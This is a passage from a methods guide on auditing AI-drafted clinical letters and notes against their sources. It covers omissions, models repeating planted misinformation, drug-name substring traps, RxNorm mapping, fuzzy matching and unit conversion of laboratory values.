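Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, use a simpler rule. Two language models grade how important each fact is, and if they disagree, the lower grade stands. This avoids a third opinion but makes errors look milder overall. Fox and colleagues also found that models given no written grading rules agreed barely more often than chance. Agreement was much higher with written rules, although that comparison used different models and more items. Agreement between human reviewers also depends on their instructions, so the definition of "major" should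 be written down before anyone starts.

### Reading back for omissions

The table contains only statements from the letter, so a fact missing from the letter has no row. Fox and colleagues tested whether language models can find such gaps when they review clinical notes. Their benchmark has 500 pairs of notes, each a clean note and a copy with one error. The error is a missing fact in 298 pairs and added or altered content in the other 202. The researchers tried eight ways of setting up a model as a judge. Depending on the setup, the judges scored the flawed copy lower in 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered content, but in only 50% to 63% of the pairs with a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

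Rewording the question did not help much, but making the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note did. Even so, the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it falsely flagged 6.2% of the complete notes. Doctors may not have the same weakness, since physicians in an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. A list is still useful for a human reviewer because it records which facts the reviewer looked for.

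The fields of a structured scenario already provide the list of items to look for in the letter. In the esketamine case, the auditor checks each field and finds a counterpart in the letter for everything except escitalopram. That omission and the citalopram error are the same mistake, so they should be counted once.

The auditor should search the entire document before recording an omission. Fox and colleagues found that 574 of the 1,791 facts they mapped in clinical notes (32%) appeared in more than one place. A letter could leave venlafaxine out of the treatment history but mention it in the closing paragraph, and an insurer's reviewer who reads only the history would think the letter omitted it. Both improved methods failed on cases like this, where a fact had disappeared from its main place but remained elsewhere.

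Reading back cannot reveal required information that is missing from the scenario. Awan and Raza counted esketamine among their most complex requests because the letter has to document enrolment in a REMS, a US safety programme for drugs with serious risks. The invented scenario has no field for enrolment, so a letter based on it will either make an unsupported claim that the patient is enrolled or be incomplete. The auditor should therefore also compare the letter with a list of required elements, and record the missing field as a fault in the scenario.

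### When the source is wrong

Several experiments have planted errors in the source to see what models do with them.

For *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) wrote 300 short patient cases, each containing one made-up laboratory test, medical condition, or sign found on examination or a scan. Physicians checked the cases, and the researchers ran them through six models with the default settings, with a prompt designed to reduce hallucinations, and with a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as predictable as possible. This produced 5,400 outputs.

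The researchers counted a hallucination whenever the model elaborated on the planted detail. One model described the non-existent "Casper-Lew Syndrome" as a rare neurological condition with fever, neck stiffness and headaches, according to HealthDay's *AI chatbots easily misled by fake medical info*. Without a warning, the models elaborated on the planted detail in 50% to 82% of cases. The warning, which Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds* describes as a one-line reminder that the information might be inaccurate, lowered the average from 66% to 44%. GPT-4o did best, and its rate fell from 53% to 23%. Changing the temperature made no significant difference.

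These percentages do not translate directly into hallucination rates for letters. If a record contains "Casper-Lew Syndrome" and a letter repeats the name, an auditor would not record a hallucination, because the letter matches its source even though the source is false. If the letter adds that the syndrome causes fever, the auditor would record one, because the claim is not in the record and no medical reference will support it.

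A follow-up, *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), found that GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. With a warning, GPT-5's rate fell to 7.67%. It could apparently detect most of the made-up details when warned, but usually adopted them otherwise.

In a larger study, published in February 2026, the same group put more than a million prompts to nine models. Some prompts used real discharge summaries with one fabricated recommendation added. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes a summary that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which several models accepted as ordinary advice. eMarketer's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* reports that the models accepted misinformation in 32% of the original prompts. That figure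 combines the hospital summaries with health myths from Reddit and short invented cases, so it is not a rate for clinical documents alone.

Planted details like these are somewhat artificial. The scoping review *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* lists the 300-vignette study among those that do not mimic real-world use, citing "intentional misrepresentation". The errors in Awan and Raza's scenarios were more ordinary, and a warning would probably help less with them, because F31.10 is a real code and looks normal in a patient's record.

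Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested a more realistic kind of error. They took the records of 300 real hospital admissions from before language models came into use and had a model write two new versions of one passage in each. The second version also mentioned a diagnosis that was not in the record, worded as an unconfirmed possibility. Another model then summarised the hospital stay from each version. The added diagnosis carried over into the summary in 24.6% of cases when it often accompanies the patient's main condition, and in 16.1% when it does not. Across five other models, the rates ranged from 5.8% to 31.2% for related diagnoses and from 2.5% to 23.9% for unrelated ones. Standard measures of summary quality did not detect the problem.

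The summaries nearly always kept the diagnosis as a possibility rather than presenting it as confirmed. The planted diagnoses were also imperfect, because a clinician who reviewed 24 cases thought only 14 involved a possibility the record did not support. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician judged that five of the seven would probably lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care.

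Each of those summaries would pass a cross-check against the record it came from. An auditor who suspects the record is wrong should leave the result as "supported" and log the suspected error separately, then try to find out who made the original entry and on what evidence. Changing the result would count an error in the record against the model. Conversely, if the esketamine patient's episode turned out to be moderate, the letter's F33.1 would be correct, but the model would still have changed the code it was given.

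### Scenario, transcript or full record

A structured scenario is easy to check against because it is short enough to search completely, so an auditor can say with confidence that it contains no citalopram. The results are difficult to apply to real patients. Awan and Raza note that their prompts supplied all the relevant clinical data, and they expect more errors when a model works from an incomplete record.

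An auditor could delete fields from the scenario to provoke hallucinations, but the results may not apply to those that arise naturally. *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* (2025) removed facts from conversations between patients and clinicians to provoke hallucinations in the summaries. A detection method's performance on these cases did not reliably predict its performance on naturally occurring hallucinations.

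With a transcript, the auditor has to find the facts before checking the document against them. The psychiatrist might call escitalopram "Lexapro", describe 20 mg as "the top dose" and say that the patient took it for "a couple of months". The auditor then has to decide whether "20 mg for 8 weeks" fairly represents that. Nobody is likely to say the code F33.2 aloud, so the auditor could check only whether it fits the diagnosis the psychiatrist described.

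Omissions take longer as well. In Asgari and colleagues' study, the transcripts averaged about 110 sentences, almost four times as many as the notes.

A note that a clinician has already written can be an unreliable reference for checking a document. Fox and colleagues compared 98 such notes, from two public collections, with the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, more than half of all discrepancies, including trivial ones, were missing facts, some of which a clinician could have left out on purpose. Other notes turned a tentative remark about a bruise or similar finding into a definite diagnosis.

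Fox and colleagues therefore had one model extract a fact sheet from each transcript and had other models check it. On consultations the researchers had written themselves, this method recovered 646 of the 650 facts they had listed. The sheets tended to be longer than the ones people wrote, so an auditor who uses this method has to decide which facts a good note needs.

A full patient record takes the most searching, and it can hold several versions of the same fact. It might contain a PHQ-9 score of 24 from March and another of 21 from May, so the letter's 24 would be a real score from the wrong date. It might also contain an F33.1 code from an earlier, milder episode. Before calling citalopram unsupported, the auditor would have to look through old prescriptions and letters from other clinics.

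Length also makes omissions harder to judge. Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, had models rewrite real clinical notes. When a Llama model rewrote notes of more than 2,000 words, the originals supported about 90% of the facts in the new versions, but the new versions included only 31% of the original facts. Giving the model the notes in smaller pieces raised that to 79%, with a slight loss of accuracy. A Mistral model kept 72% without the notes being split.

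An auditor who checked only the claims in the Llama versions would have given them a good score. But a discharge summary is supposed to leave out most of the record, so it can be good even if it keeps only a small share of the facts. For a long record, the auditor should decide beforehand what the document must include, such as medication changes and pending test results, and check for those items.

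## Checking drug names, and how substring matching misreads them

A document can name the right drug and still describe the wrong treatment, so a statement about a drug must match the source on up to six points to pass. In the table, the ingredient, dose and status errors come from Fox and colleagues' census of scribe notes, and the other three are invented examples.

| Point | In the source | In the document | Why the difference matters |
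|---|---|---|---|
| Ingredient | Ibuprofen | Nifedipine | A painkiller becomes a blood-pressure drug |
| Salt or release form | Metoprolol succinate | Metoprolol tartrate | The succinate is a slow-release, once-a-day tablet, while patients usually take the tartrate twice a day |
| Dose | Paracetamol, up to 1,000 mg at a time | Paracetamol, 500 mg at a time | The patient gets half the intended dose |
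| Frequency | Methotrexate once a week | Methotrexate once a day | Daily methotrexate at a weekly dose can kill |
| Duration | Escitalopram for 8 weeks | Escitalopram for 3 weeks | An insurer may not accept the shorter course as a proper attempt |
| Status | A choice between two antibiotics | Both antibiotics prescribed | The patient may take two drugs instead of one |

Source records often leave out details such as the salt. If the record has only "metoprolol" and the letter has "metoprolol succinate", the auditor should record the added salt as unsupported. If the letter shortens "venlafaxine XR" to "venlafaxine", that is an omission. A wrong dose still counts as a clinical value in the tally, but the auditor has to check it together with its drug, because "20 mg" alone could belong to any drug in the letter.

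### Medication errors in the scribe notes

Fox and colleagues estimate that the 111 findings about allergies and medication lists correspond to about 47 distinct errors. They come from 33 consultations, and all three scribes produced some of them. The reviewing models rated 71 of the findings highly important.

In one consultation, the patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the note listed nifedipine, which nobody had mentioned. In another, the clinician prescribed Cetraben, a moisturiser for dry skin, but the note listed cetirizine, an antihistamine. Both wrong drugs are real, so a check that looks only for invalid drug names would accept them.

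The halved paracetamol dose is harder to catch. The clinician told the patient to take up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day, a daily maximum of 4,000 mg. The note omitted the word "two" and gave the dose as "500mg up to four times daily", a maximum of 2,000 mg. The drug name, strength and frequency all appear in the transcript, so a program that checks each one separately finds no error.

During a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible on the recording, but the note recorded a definite aspirin allergy. Doctors give aspirin early when they suspect a heart attack, so this entry could lead someone to withhold it. Another note made the opposite error, recording a prescription but omitting the patient's allergy status, although the clinician had asked about allergies and the patient had answered.

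In a separate group of 14 findings, from four consultations, the notes recorded options as prescriptions or orders. The two antibiotics in the table belong to this group. The reviewing models rated 13 of the 14 highly important.

Software tends to recognise drug names better than doses or status. *Knowledge-augmented Agentic AI for Mental Health Medication Information Seeking* (2026) tested language models on text written by patients. The best model reached an F1 score of 0.969 for drug names, but F1 scores for doses ranged from 0.523 to 0.751. F1 combines precision (the share of reported items that are right) with recall (the share of real items found). Patients describe their doses in many ways, so doses in a formal letter should be easier to recognise.

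*Characterizing Treatment-Context Medication Evidence Across Clinic Notes and Structured EHR Medication History* (Jiang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on status. Jiang and colleagues labelled drug mentions in clinic notes from a single American centre, then audited a random sample of the labels. Among the 582 mentions clear enough to judge, the labels agreed with the audit on the drug name in 92.1%, but on the action, such as starting or stopping the drug, in only 53.3%. They could not establish whether independent people had done the audit, so the exact figures are less reliable than the gap between them.

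### How a substring search works

The simplest automatic check searches one text for a string of characters taken from another. The program compares the string with the start of the text, letter by letter, and moves along one place after each mismatch. A search for "citalopram" in "escitalopram" fails at the "e" and again at the "s", but all ten letters match from the "c", so the program reports a match for citalopram. It doesn't check the two letters in front unless a programmer has added that step.

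Awan and Raza had this problem when they checked their letters for invented drugs. Their software detected citalopram in a psychiatry letter whose scenario did not include it, but the letter correctly had "escitalopram". Their check for informal language similarly flagged the "lol" in carvedilol, a heart drug. Atenolol, bisoprolol and metoprolol also end in "lol", so that check could flag almost any letter about a patient on a beta blocker.

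A line-by-line review of the software's scores for the letters uncovered the "lol" incident and led to 62 corrections, all of them upward. Awan and Raza attribute the errors to overly narrow string matching. For example, the software did not accept "right heart catheterization" where the scenario had "RHC", or "Medicare Administrative Contractor" where it had "Medicare".

"Narrow" describes those two examples well, but the "lol" match was too loose. Both faults lowered a letter's score, but they need opposite fixes. The software needs more synonyms so that it recognises "RHC", and stricter rules about where a word begins so that it ignores the "lol" in "carvedilol".

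Although every correction raised a score, some of the remaining scores may be too high. The review concentrated on credit that the software had wrongly withheld, and Awan and Raza acknowledge that they did not systematically look for inflated scores. A loose match can easily inflate a score by crediting a drug that is not in the letter.

### False alarms and missed errors

Whether a substring match causes a false alarm or a missed error depends on which text the program searches. Three checks are common:

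- **Letter scan:** search the letter for every name in a drug dictionary, and report any that is not on the scenario's list of drugs.
- **Source lookup:** take each drug named in the letter and search for it in the scenario's text.
- **Coverage check:** take each drug in the scenario and search for it in the letter.

If all three use substring searches, they give these results:

| Scenario | Letter | Letter scan | Source lookup | Coverage check |
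|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escitalopram | Escitalopram | **False alarm** (reports citalopram) | Passes, correctly | Passes, correctly |
| Escitalopram | Citalopram | Reports citalopram, correctly | **Missed error** | Reports escitalopram missing, correctly |
| Citalopram | Escitalopram | Reports escitalopram, correctly | Reports escitalopram, correctly | **Missed error** |

The second row shows the error in the invented esketamine letter, and a source lookup would have missed it. The false alarm in the first row takes a reviewer about a minute to check. The missed errors are more serious because nothing prompts anyone to look at them.

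Awan and Raza do not describe their search in detail, but the false alarm suggests that their software compared names with the scenario more strictly than it searched the letter. If it had also searched the scenario by substring, it would have found "citalopram" inside "escitalopram" and raised no alarm. But it would also have raised no alarm if the letter had wrongly named citalopram.

*An end-to-end hybrid algorithm for automated medication discrepancy detection* describes software that missed errors of this kind when comparing clinical notes with prescriptions. It missed some because it matched methylprednisolone with prednisolone, and others because one side listed more ingredients than the other, as with albuterol (an asthma drug) and a combination of ipratropium and albuterol.

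### Names that contain other names

The table lists more drug names that appear inside longer ones. The US Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP, 2024) publishes a list of drug names that people confuse, and the last column shows whether each pair is on it.

| Shorter name | Longer name | Clinical difference | On the ISMP list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omeprazole | Esomeprazole | Both reduce stomach acid. Esomeprazole is one of the two mirror-image forms that make up omeprazole, and an insurer may want the patient to try omeprazole first | No |
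| Chloroquine | Hydroxychloroquine | Chloroquine is mainly a malaria drug. Hydroxychloroquine also treats lupus and rheumatoid arthritis, and the safe doses differ | No |
| Prednisolone | Methylprednisolone | Both are steroids, but 4 mg of methylprednisolone is about as strong as 5 mg of prednisolone | No |
| Epinephrine | Norepinephrine | Epinephrine treats severe allergic reactions and cardiac arrest. Norepinephrine raises dangerously low blood pressure, usually through a continuous drip | No |
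| Tretinoin | Isotretinoin | Tretinoin is usually an acne cream. Isotretinoin is a capsule for severe acne and can cause serious birth defects | Yes |
| Leucovorin | Levoleucovorin | Levoleucovorin contains only the active form, so patients need about half the dose | Yes |
| Trastuzumab | Ado-trastuzumab emtansine | The second drug is the same cancer antibody with chemotherapy attached, and the doses differ | Yes |

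The ISMP list also includes citalopram and escitalopram, which were added in an update of more than 80 pairs, as MDedge reported. But four of the seven pairs in the table are missing, because ISMP collects names that people mix up, whether or not one contains the other. The list also doesn't predict a scribe's errors very well, since it doesn't pair ibuprofen with nifedipine or Cetraben with cetirizine.

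An auditor can get a complete set of contained names from whatever drug dictionary the checking program uses:

```
for each pair of different names (a, b) in the dictionary:
    if a occurs inside b:
        add (a, b) to the list of traps
```

The ISMP list is still worth giving to human reviewers because it includes names that a tired reader might confuse but a substring search would not. For instance, it pairs Spravato, the brand name of esketamine, with Steglatro, a diabetes drug.

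### Matching whole words, longest names first

The first repair is to accept a match only when it is a whole word:

```
function whole_word(name, text):
    for each place where name occurs in text:
        if no letter or digit touches it on either side:
            return true
    return false
```

"Citalopram" no longer matches "escitalopram", because the letter "s" comes directly before it, and "lol" no longer matches "carvedilol". This rule alone fixes the first four pairs in the table, as well as tretinoin and leucovorin.

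The rule still wrongly matches "trastuzumab" in "ado-trastuzumab emtansine", because the hyphen before the name and the space after it make it count as a separate word. The same happens with "albuterol" in "ipratropium-albuterol". The rule can also miss drugs that a simple substring search would find. Peters, Kapusnik-Uner and colleagues (2011), in *An Approximate Matching Method for Clinical Drug Names*, give the example "Atripla600-200-300MG", where the name of the HIV drug Atripla runs into its dose. Their program splits letters from digits before it searches for the name.

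The second repair is to look for the longest names first and let each match claim its part of the text:

```
sort the dictionary from longest name to shortest
for each name:
    for each whole-word match in the text:
        if no earlier match has claimed these characters:
            record the name and claim the characters
```

Once the program has matched "ado-trastuzumab emtansine", it excludes those characters from later searches, so the search for "trastuzumab" can't match part of the longer name. This also keeps "metoprolol succinate" and "insulin glargine" each as a single name. But the dictionary has to include the longer name in the form the letter uses. If the dictionary has "ipratropium-albuterol" and the letter has "albuterol with ipratropium", the program will record two separate drugs.

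Some brand names are also ordinary English words. Kho, Sheth and Bodenreider (2019), in *Automatic Identification of Individual Drugs in Death Certificates*, removed eight of them from their search list, including Today, Tomorrow and Thrive. Some real drug names also produced false matches, such as "iron" in "iron deficiency anemia". Word-boundary rules can't prevent these errors, because the whole word matches and only its meaning differs.

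### Mapping names to ingredients with RxNorm

A letter that uses "Lexapro" where the scenario has "escitalopram" is correct, but substring matching can't link the two names. The program needs a table that maps brand names and synonyms to ingredients.

RxNorm is the usual source for checking American drug names. The National Library of Medicine's *RxNorm Overview* explains that RxNorm collects drug names from many databases, groups those with the same meaning into a concept, and gives each concept an identifier. For example, "NAPROXEN 250MG TAB,UD" and "naproxen@250 mg@ORAL@TABLET" share the identifier 198013. RxNorm also links each product to its ingredients and brand names, so a program can look up Prozac and find its ingredient, fluoxetine.

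RxNorm names drugs at several levels of detail, which are listed in the National Library of Medicine's *Appendix 5*. Fluoxetine is an "ingredient", while fluoxetine hydrochloride is a "precise ingredient", a term that mostly covers salts and isomers (forms of a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement). Products with several ingredients have a separate level. An auditor has to use the same level for both documents, or "fluoxetine" and "fluoxetine hydrochloride" will look like two drugs.

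The National Library of Medicine's *findRxcuiByString* documents the search function. An exact search ignores only capitalization, so it finds nothing for "Lipitor 10 mg Tab". A normalized search finds a match because it also ignores word order, punctuation and salts, and expands abbreviations such as "hctz" (hydrochlorothiazide).

Ignoring salts helps to identify the ingredient but loses one of the six points that the auditor needs to check. Peters and colleagues show how the process turns "METOPROLOL SUCCINATE 200MG TAB" into "200 metoprolol mg tablet". After that step the program cannot tell the succinate from the tartrate, a pair on the ISMP list. The salt and the release form therefore need their own fields before the search begins:

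```
function identify(name):
    store the salt and release form separately
    if name is in the local list of aliases:
        return its ingredients
    result = exact RxNorm search
    if result is empty:
        result = normalized RxNorm search
    if result leads to exactly one set of ingredients:
        return that set
    otherwise return "unresolved"
```

The program should send RxNorm only the drug name, without the dose. *Ontology-Based Medication Named Entity Recognition Using Pretrained Transformer Models* explains that when software fails to separate a substance from the dosage instruction beside it, any later attempt to assign the substance a code goes wrong.

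The local list of aliases covers names that RxNorm lacks or that one clinic writes in its own way. Jiang and colleagues tested such a list on 5,360 drug mentions from patients set aside for testing. Comparing the text directly gave the right label for 81.25% of the mentions. Tidying spacing, punctuation and word variants raised this to 86.74%, and a curated list of aliases raised it to 93.58%. Public synonyms, including those from RxNorm, reached only 74.16% without the local list.

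The comparison probably overstates the benefit of the local list, because Jiang and colleagues scored every method against their own project's labels, which they had created using some of the same terminology. A public synonym could be correct and still not match the label they had chosen. An auditor can reasonably expect local aliases to help, though not necessarily by the same amount.

RxNorm covers prescription drugs and many over-the-counter drugs sold in the United States, but not dietary supplements, medical devices or the contrast media used in scans. Cetraben is a British skin product, so a program that relies only on RxNorm may well fail to recognise the name. British audits need a source that covers British products, such as the NHS dictionary of medicines and devices.

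### Misspellings and fuzzy matching

The steps so far cannot identify a new misspelling of a drug name. Fuzzy matching deals with this by accepting the nearest known name. One common measure of nearness is edit distance, the minimum number of letters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one word into the other.

If a clinician types "escitolapram", two letters are wrong, so the edit distance from "escitalopram" is two. The distance from "citalopram" to "escitalopram" is also two, because "citalopram" lacks the first two letters. A program that uses edit distance to accept the misspelling will therefore also accept citalopram as escitalopram, which brings back the look-alike error that whole-word matching had fixed.

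A stricter limit of one letter is safer, but it can still confuse two drugs. Iodine is one letter away from Lodine, a brand of the painkiller etodolac, and both names are on the ISMP list. Kho and colleagues generated more than three million one-letter misspellings of drug names. After removing those that sounded wrong, were very short or were ordinary English words, they still had to discard 63 that were the names of other drugs, such as protamine and Nexavar.

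Another measure divides the number of words that two descriptions share by the number of distinct words across both. Peters and colleagues show how this can fail with "alprazolam 5 mg chewable tablet", a product that RxNorm does not contain. "Lamotrigine 5 mg chewable tablet" shares four of the six distinct words, so it scores 4/6, or 0.67, even though alprazolam treats anxiety and lamotrigine treats epilepsy. "Alprazolam 0.5 mg oral tablet" has the right drug but would score only 3/7, or 0.43.

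For this reason, their method looks for the drug name first and then compares the other words. They tested it on product names that ordinary RxNorm searches had failed to find, and the right product came first in 68% to 85% of the cases with a match, depending on the data. A wrong first choice could still be the right drug in a different strength or form. They compare the method to a spelling checker that offers suggestions, and accept that it may find more names but with lower precision. The National Library of Medicine's *getApproximateMatch* still returns a ranked list of candidates, and the caller has to decide which, if any, is right.

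Fuzzy matching works well in some studies. *preon*, a tool for cancer research, reached an F1 score of 87% for drug names with exact matching. Comparing fragments of words added four percentage points, and edit distance added another four. *Replicating medication trend studies using ad hoc information extraction* used a search that tolerates spelling errors and still reached a precision of 0.997, with only 15 false matches among more than 5,500 reported drugs. Fuzzy matching caused a few of those, such as matching "diabetes" to "diabetex". But in Jiang and colleagues' test, three kinds of fuzzy matching did no better than tidying up the text alone.

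Language models can also repair misspelled names. In *RxMap*, Korpela, Rubin and colleagues (2026) tested this on 22,624 medication entries from an American survey. RxNorm matching alone scored an F1 of 0.859 and had trouble with entries such as "BENZONATE" and the truncated "SULFAMET". Adding a language model raised the score to 0.966. The remaining errors included wrong salts and loss of detail, such as "vitamin D" for cholecalciferol.

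Even their answer key may contain a look-alike error. It maps "DIPHEN-ATROP" to diphenhydramine (an antihistamine) and atropine, but the abbreviation more likely stands for diphenoxylate and atropine, a common treatment for diarrhoea.

These tools are meant for cleaning up research data, where nearly every entry is an attempt to write the name of the right drug. An auditor is looking for wrong drugs, so a program that replaces each name with the nearest one in the source can erase the evidence. It is safest to search the entire dictionary for an exact match first. "Citalopram" is a valid name, so the search stops there without comparing it to escitalopram. Fuzzy matching should be used only for names with no exact match, and a person should review its suggestions.

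### Comparing the two lists

Once the program has identified the drugs in both documents, it can compare them as sets:

```
only_in_letter = letter_drugs - source_drugs
only_in_source = source_drugs - letter_drugs
for each drug in both sets:
    compare salt, release form, dose, frequency, duration, status
```

Showing the two leftover lists side by side helps a reviewer spot a swap, such as citalopram for escitalopram in the esketamine case.

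The program can miss errors in combination products if it breaks every product into ingredients and puts them all into one set. A letter that mentions only albuterol may then pass when the patient takes an inhaler with ipratropium and albuterol. Treating each product as a unit with its own list of ingredients is safer. The program will then flag a letter that correctly describes a combination pill as two drugs, but a pharmacist can dismiss that false alarm quickly.

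Insulin causes a different problem, because products with the same ingredient are not always interchangeable. ISMP lists Humulin R U-100 and Humulin R U-500 as a confusing pair. Both contain regular human insulin, but U-500 is five times as concentrated. A check that compares only ingredients will accept one in place of the other, so the program has to compare concentrations as well.

A set also contains each drug only once, so if a patient's dose has changed over time, the program may compare the letter with the wrong dose. Each course of treatment needs its own entry with its dates.

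Negated mentions are probably the most awkward case. If the record contains "has never taken lithium" and the letter contains "lithium did not help", the name appears in both documents, so the check passes. An invented aspirin allergy also passes if the source mentions aspirin for any other reason. So the program has to record whether the patient takes the drug, has stopped it, has only discussed it, has never had it or is allergic to it. Searching for words such as "no", "never" and "allergic" near the name helps, but it will misread "never missed a dose of lithium".

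A drug name missing from the source is weaker evidence of a hallucination when the source is a full patient record. Jiang and colleagues compared 27,552 drug mentions in clinic notes with the patients' structured medication histories. Only 16.7% had an exact match at the same visit. The figure rose to 90.2% when they also accepted the same ingredient or broad class of drug and looked up to 30 days either side of the note. Much of the increase came from matches on class, which can pair two different drugs. An auditor can widen the dates to find a missing prescription, but should not accept a match on class alone.

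The comparison also covers only the drugs that the program found. On a subset of notes about changes in treatment, Jiang and colleagues' own system found 75.6% of the drugs in the reference list, and 77.5% of what it reported was correct. MedXN, an older tool that they ran without adjustment, found slightly more (79.0%), but only 36.3% of what it reported was correct by the study's labels. If a program misses a quarter of the drugs in a letter, any invented drug among them goes unchecked.

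### The same fault in doses and codes

A search for "5 mg" also finds "25 mg". Whole-word matching fixes this, because there is no word break between the 2 and the 5, but it still finds "5 mg" in "2.5 mg", because the decimal point counts as a word break. It also misses matches between equal amounts written in different units, such as 500 mg and 0.5 g.

The program should therefore read the whole number with its unit, convert it to a standard unit and compare the values. It also has to link each dose to its drug, or a letter that swaps the doses of two drugs will pass. For tablets, it can calculate the daily total by multiplying the number of tablets per dose by the strength and the number of doses a day. In the paracetamol case, this gives 2 × 500 × 4 = 4,000 mg for the transcript and 1 × 500 × 4 = 2,000 mg for the note, which exposes the error that checking each number separately missed.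 Daily totals do not show a wrong schedule, however, because one 20 mg tablet twice a day and two 20 mg tablets once a day give the same total.

Substring matching also misreads diagnosis codes. A search for "N18.3", the code for stage 3 chronic kidney disease, also finds "N18.31", the more specific code for stage 3a. Requiring a whole word solves that case, but a search for "N18" would still match "N18.31", because the full stop after the 8 counts as the end of a word. The program should extract each code in full and test whether the two codes are identical.

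### What a person still has to check

After these steps, a reviewer should receive:

- names that the program could not identify, with any fuzzy suggestions beside them
- drugs that appear in only one of the two documents
- differences in salt, release form, dose, frequency, duration or status
- negated drugs and allergies, even when the program reports agreement
- combination products and insulins
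- a random sample of the drugs that passed

After all their automatic steps, Jiang and colleagues had 1,750 disagreements left in the full data, and ten terms accounted for a third of them. The most common was Temodar, a brand of chemotherapy. When an unidentified name keeps appearing, the reviewer should look it up, add it to the local aliases and run the check again.

The random sample is meant to find missed errors, which never appear among the leftovers. If most letters are right, the sample may contain very few errors, so the auditor should also test the program with planted ones, using the list of contained names. For example, the auditor can replace "escitalopram" with "citalopram" in a correct letter and run the check, then restore the letter, make the same change in the scenario and run the check again. If the program passes either version, it is still matching substrings somewhere.

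## Checking laboratory values and other clinical numbers

A laboratory result in a letter has five parts: the test, the value, the unit, the date and the origin. The origin is whether somebody measured the number, recalled it or calculated it from other numbers. Suppose a record contains a fasting glucose of 126 mg/dL, which a laboratory measured on 12 May 2026. In each row of this table, only one part is wrong.

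| Wrong part | In the document | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Random glucose, 126 mg/dL | After a fast, 126 is the threshold for diabetes. Soon after a meal, it is unremarkable |
| Value | 162 mg/dL | Two swapped digits make the patient's blood sugar look much worse |
| Unit | 126 mmol/L | This is 18 times as high and would be an emergency |
| Date | 12 May 2025 | An insurer may reject the result as out of date |
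| Origin | The patient remembers a result of 126 mg/dL | An insurer may want a laboratory report instead |

Confusing one test with another can cause further errors. For example, misreading a haemoglobin result as HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over about three months) can lead to a false diabetes code.

Hospital notes often contain items with one wrong detail, such as the time or the value. In *Towards Error-Free EHRs* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators compared 8,042 items from 105 notes with the tables in the same patients' records. They found 2,195 items that the tables contradicted or did not support. Of the items that conflicted with the tables, 81.7% did so in only one column. Time accounted for 50.3% of the conflicts and values for 30.5%. The notes date from before language models, so these are human errors.

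Almost half of the discrepancies (48.7%) were items with no matching entry in the tables. The share was higher in nursing notes because nurses' bedside observations are often not recorded in the tables. A number missing from the tables may therefore still be real.

### Numbers in the scribe notes

Two groups of errors in the census by Fox and colleagues concern measurements. One contains 21 findings about diabetes results from four consultations, and all three scribes contributed to it. In one transcript, a speaker recalled an HbA1c of about 7.7% from memory, but the note recorded 7.0%. A common treatment target is 7%, so the note made it look as if the patient had reached it. Even a note that gave 7.7% would have needed to say that the figure was approximate and recalled, because nobody was reading from a laboratory report.

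The other group has 13 findings, also from four consultations, in which notes presented unmeasured or garbled values as observed vital signs. One patient had taken their temperature at home, and the note listed it as an observed reading of 13.7°C, so both the value and its origin were wrong. A program that rejects implausible body temperatures would catch the value, but it would not catch a correctly copied home reading listed as the clinician's own measurement. A range check would also miss the HbA1c error, because 7.0% is an ordinary result.

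The reviewing models upheld 37 of the 115 proposed errors in doses or measured values (32.2%), a higher share than for any other kind of error. Fox and colleagues say this is because a reviewer can tell whether such an error is real by looking at the text.

### Converting units and rounding

Many countries report HbA1c in mmol/mol, while the United States uses per cent. Glucose also has two common units. The conversions are:

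```
HbA1c in mmol/mol = 10.93 × HbA1c in per cent − 23.5
glucose in mmol/L = glucose in mg/dL ÷ 18
```

| Source | Document | Working | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HbA1c 7.0% | 53 mmol/mol | 10.93 × 7.0 − 23.5 = 53.0 | Supported |
| HbA1c 7.7% | 53 mmol/mol | 10.93 × 7.7 − 23.5 = 60.7 | Contradicted |
| Glucose 126 mg/dL | 7.0 mmol/L | 126 ÷ 18 = 7.0 | Supported |
| Glucose 7.0 mmol/L | 7.0 mg/dL | 7.0 × 18 = 126 | Contradicted |
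| HbA1c fell by 0.7 percentage points | Fell by 8 mmol/mol | 10.93 × 0.7 = 7.7 | Supported |
| Body mass index 34.6 | 35 | 34.6 rounds to 35 | Supported, but see below |

The fifth row leaves out the 23.5 because it cancels when one result is subtracted from another. A program that applied the whole formula to the change would turn a fall of 0.7 points into a rise of about 16 mmol/mol.

To allow for rounding, the auditor should convert the more precise number into the unit of the less precise one, round it to the same number of decimal places and check that the two match. If the source has 7.0 mmol/L, a letter with 126 mg/dL passes because 126 converts to 7.0, but a letter with 130 mg/dL fails because 130 converts to 7.2.

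Correct rounding can still mislead. If an insurer pays for a treatment only when the patient's body mass index is at least 35, a letter that rounds 34.6 up to 35 makes an ineligible patient look eligible. The auditor should flag any rounding that moves a number across a threshold the reader will use. The auditor should also check that the document keeps signs such as "<", since a laboratory result of "<5" means the true value could be anywhere below 5.

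### Choosing among repeated results

Suppose a patient has three HbA1c results: 8.9% in January, 9.4% in March and 7.7% in May. A letter written in June could quote any of them and match the record. These rules settle which one to compare:

1. If the letter gives a date, use the result from that date.
2. If it describes the result as "current" or "latest", or gives no date, use the last result before the letter was written.
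3. If it describes a highest or lowest value, look at every result in the period.
4. Ignore results that arrived after the letter.

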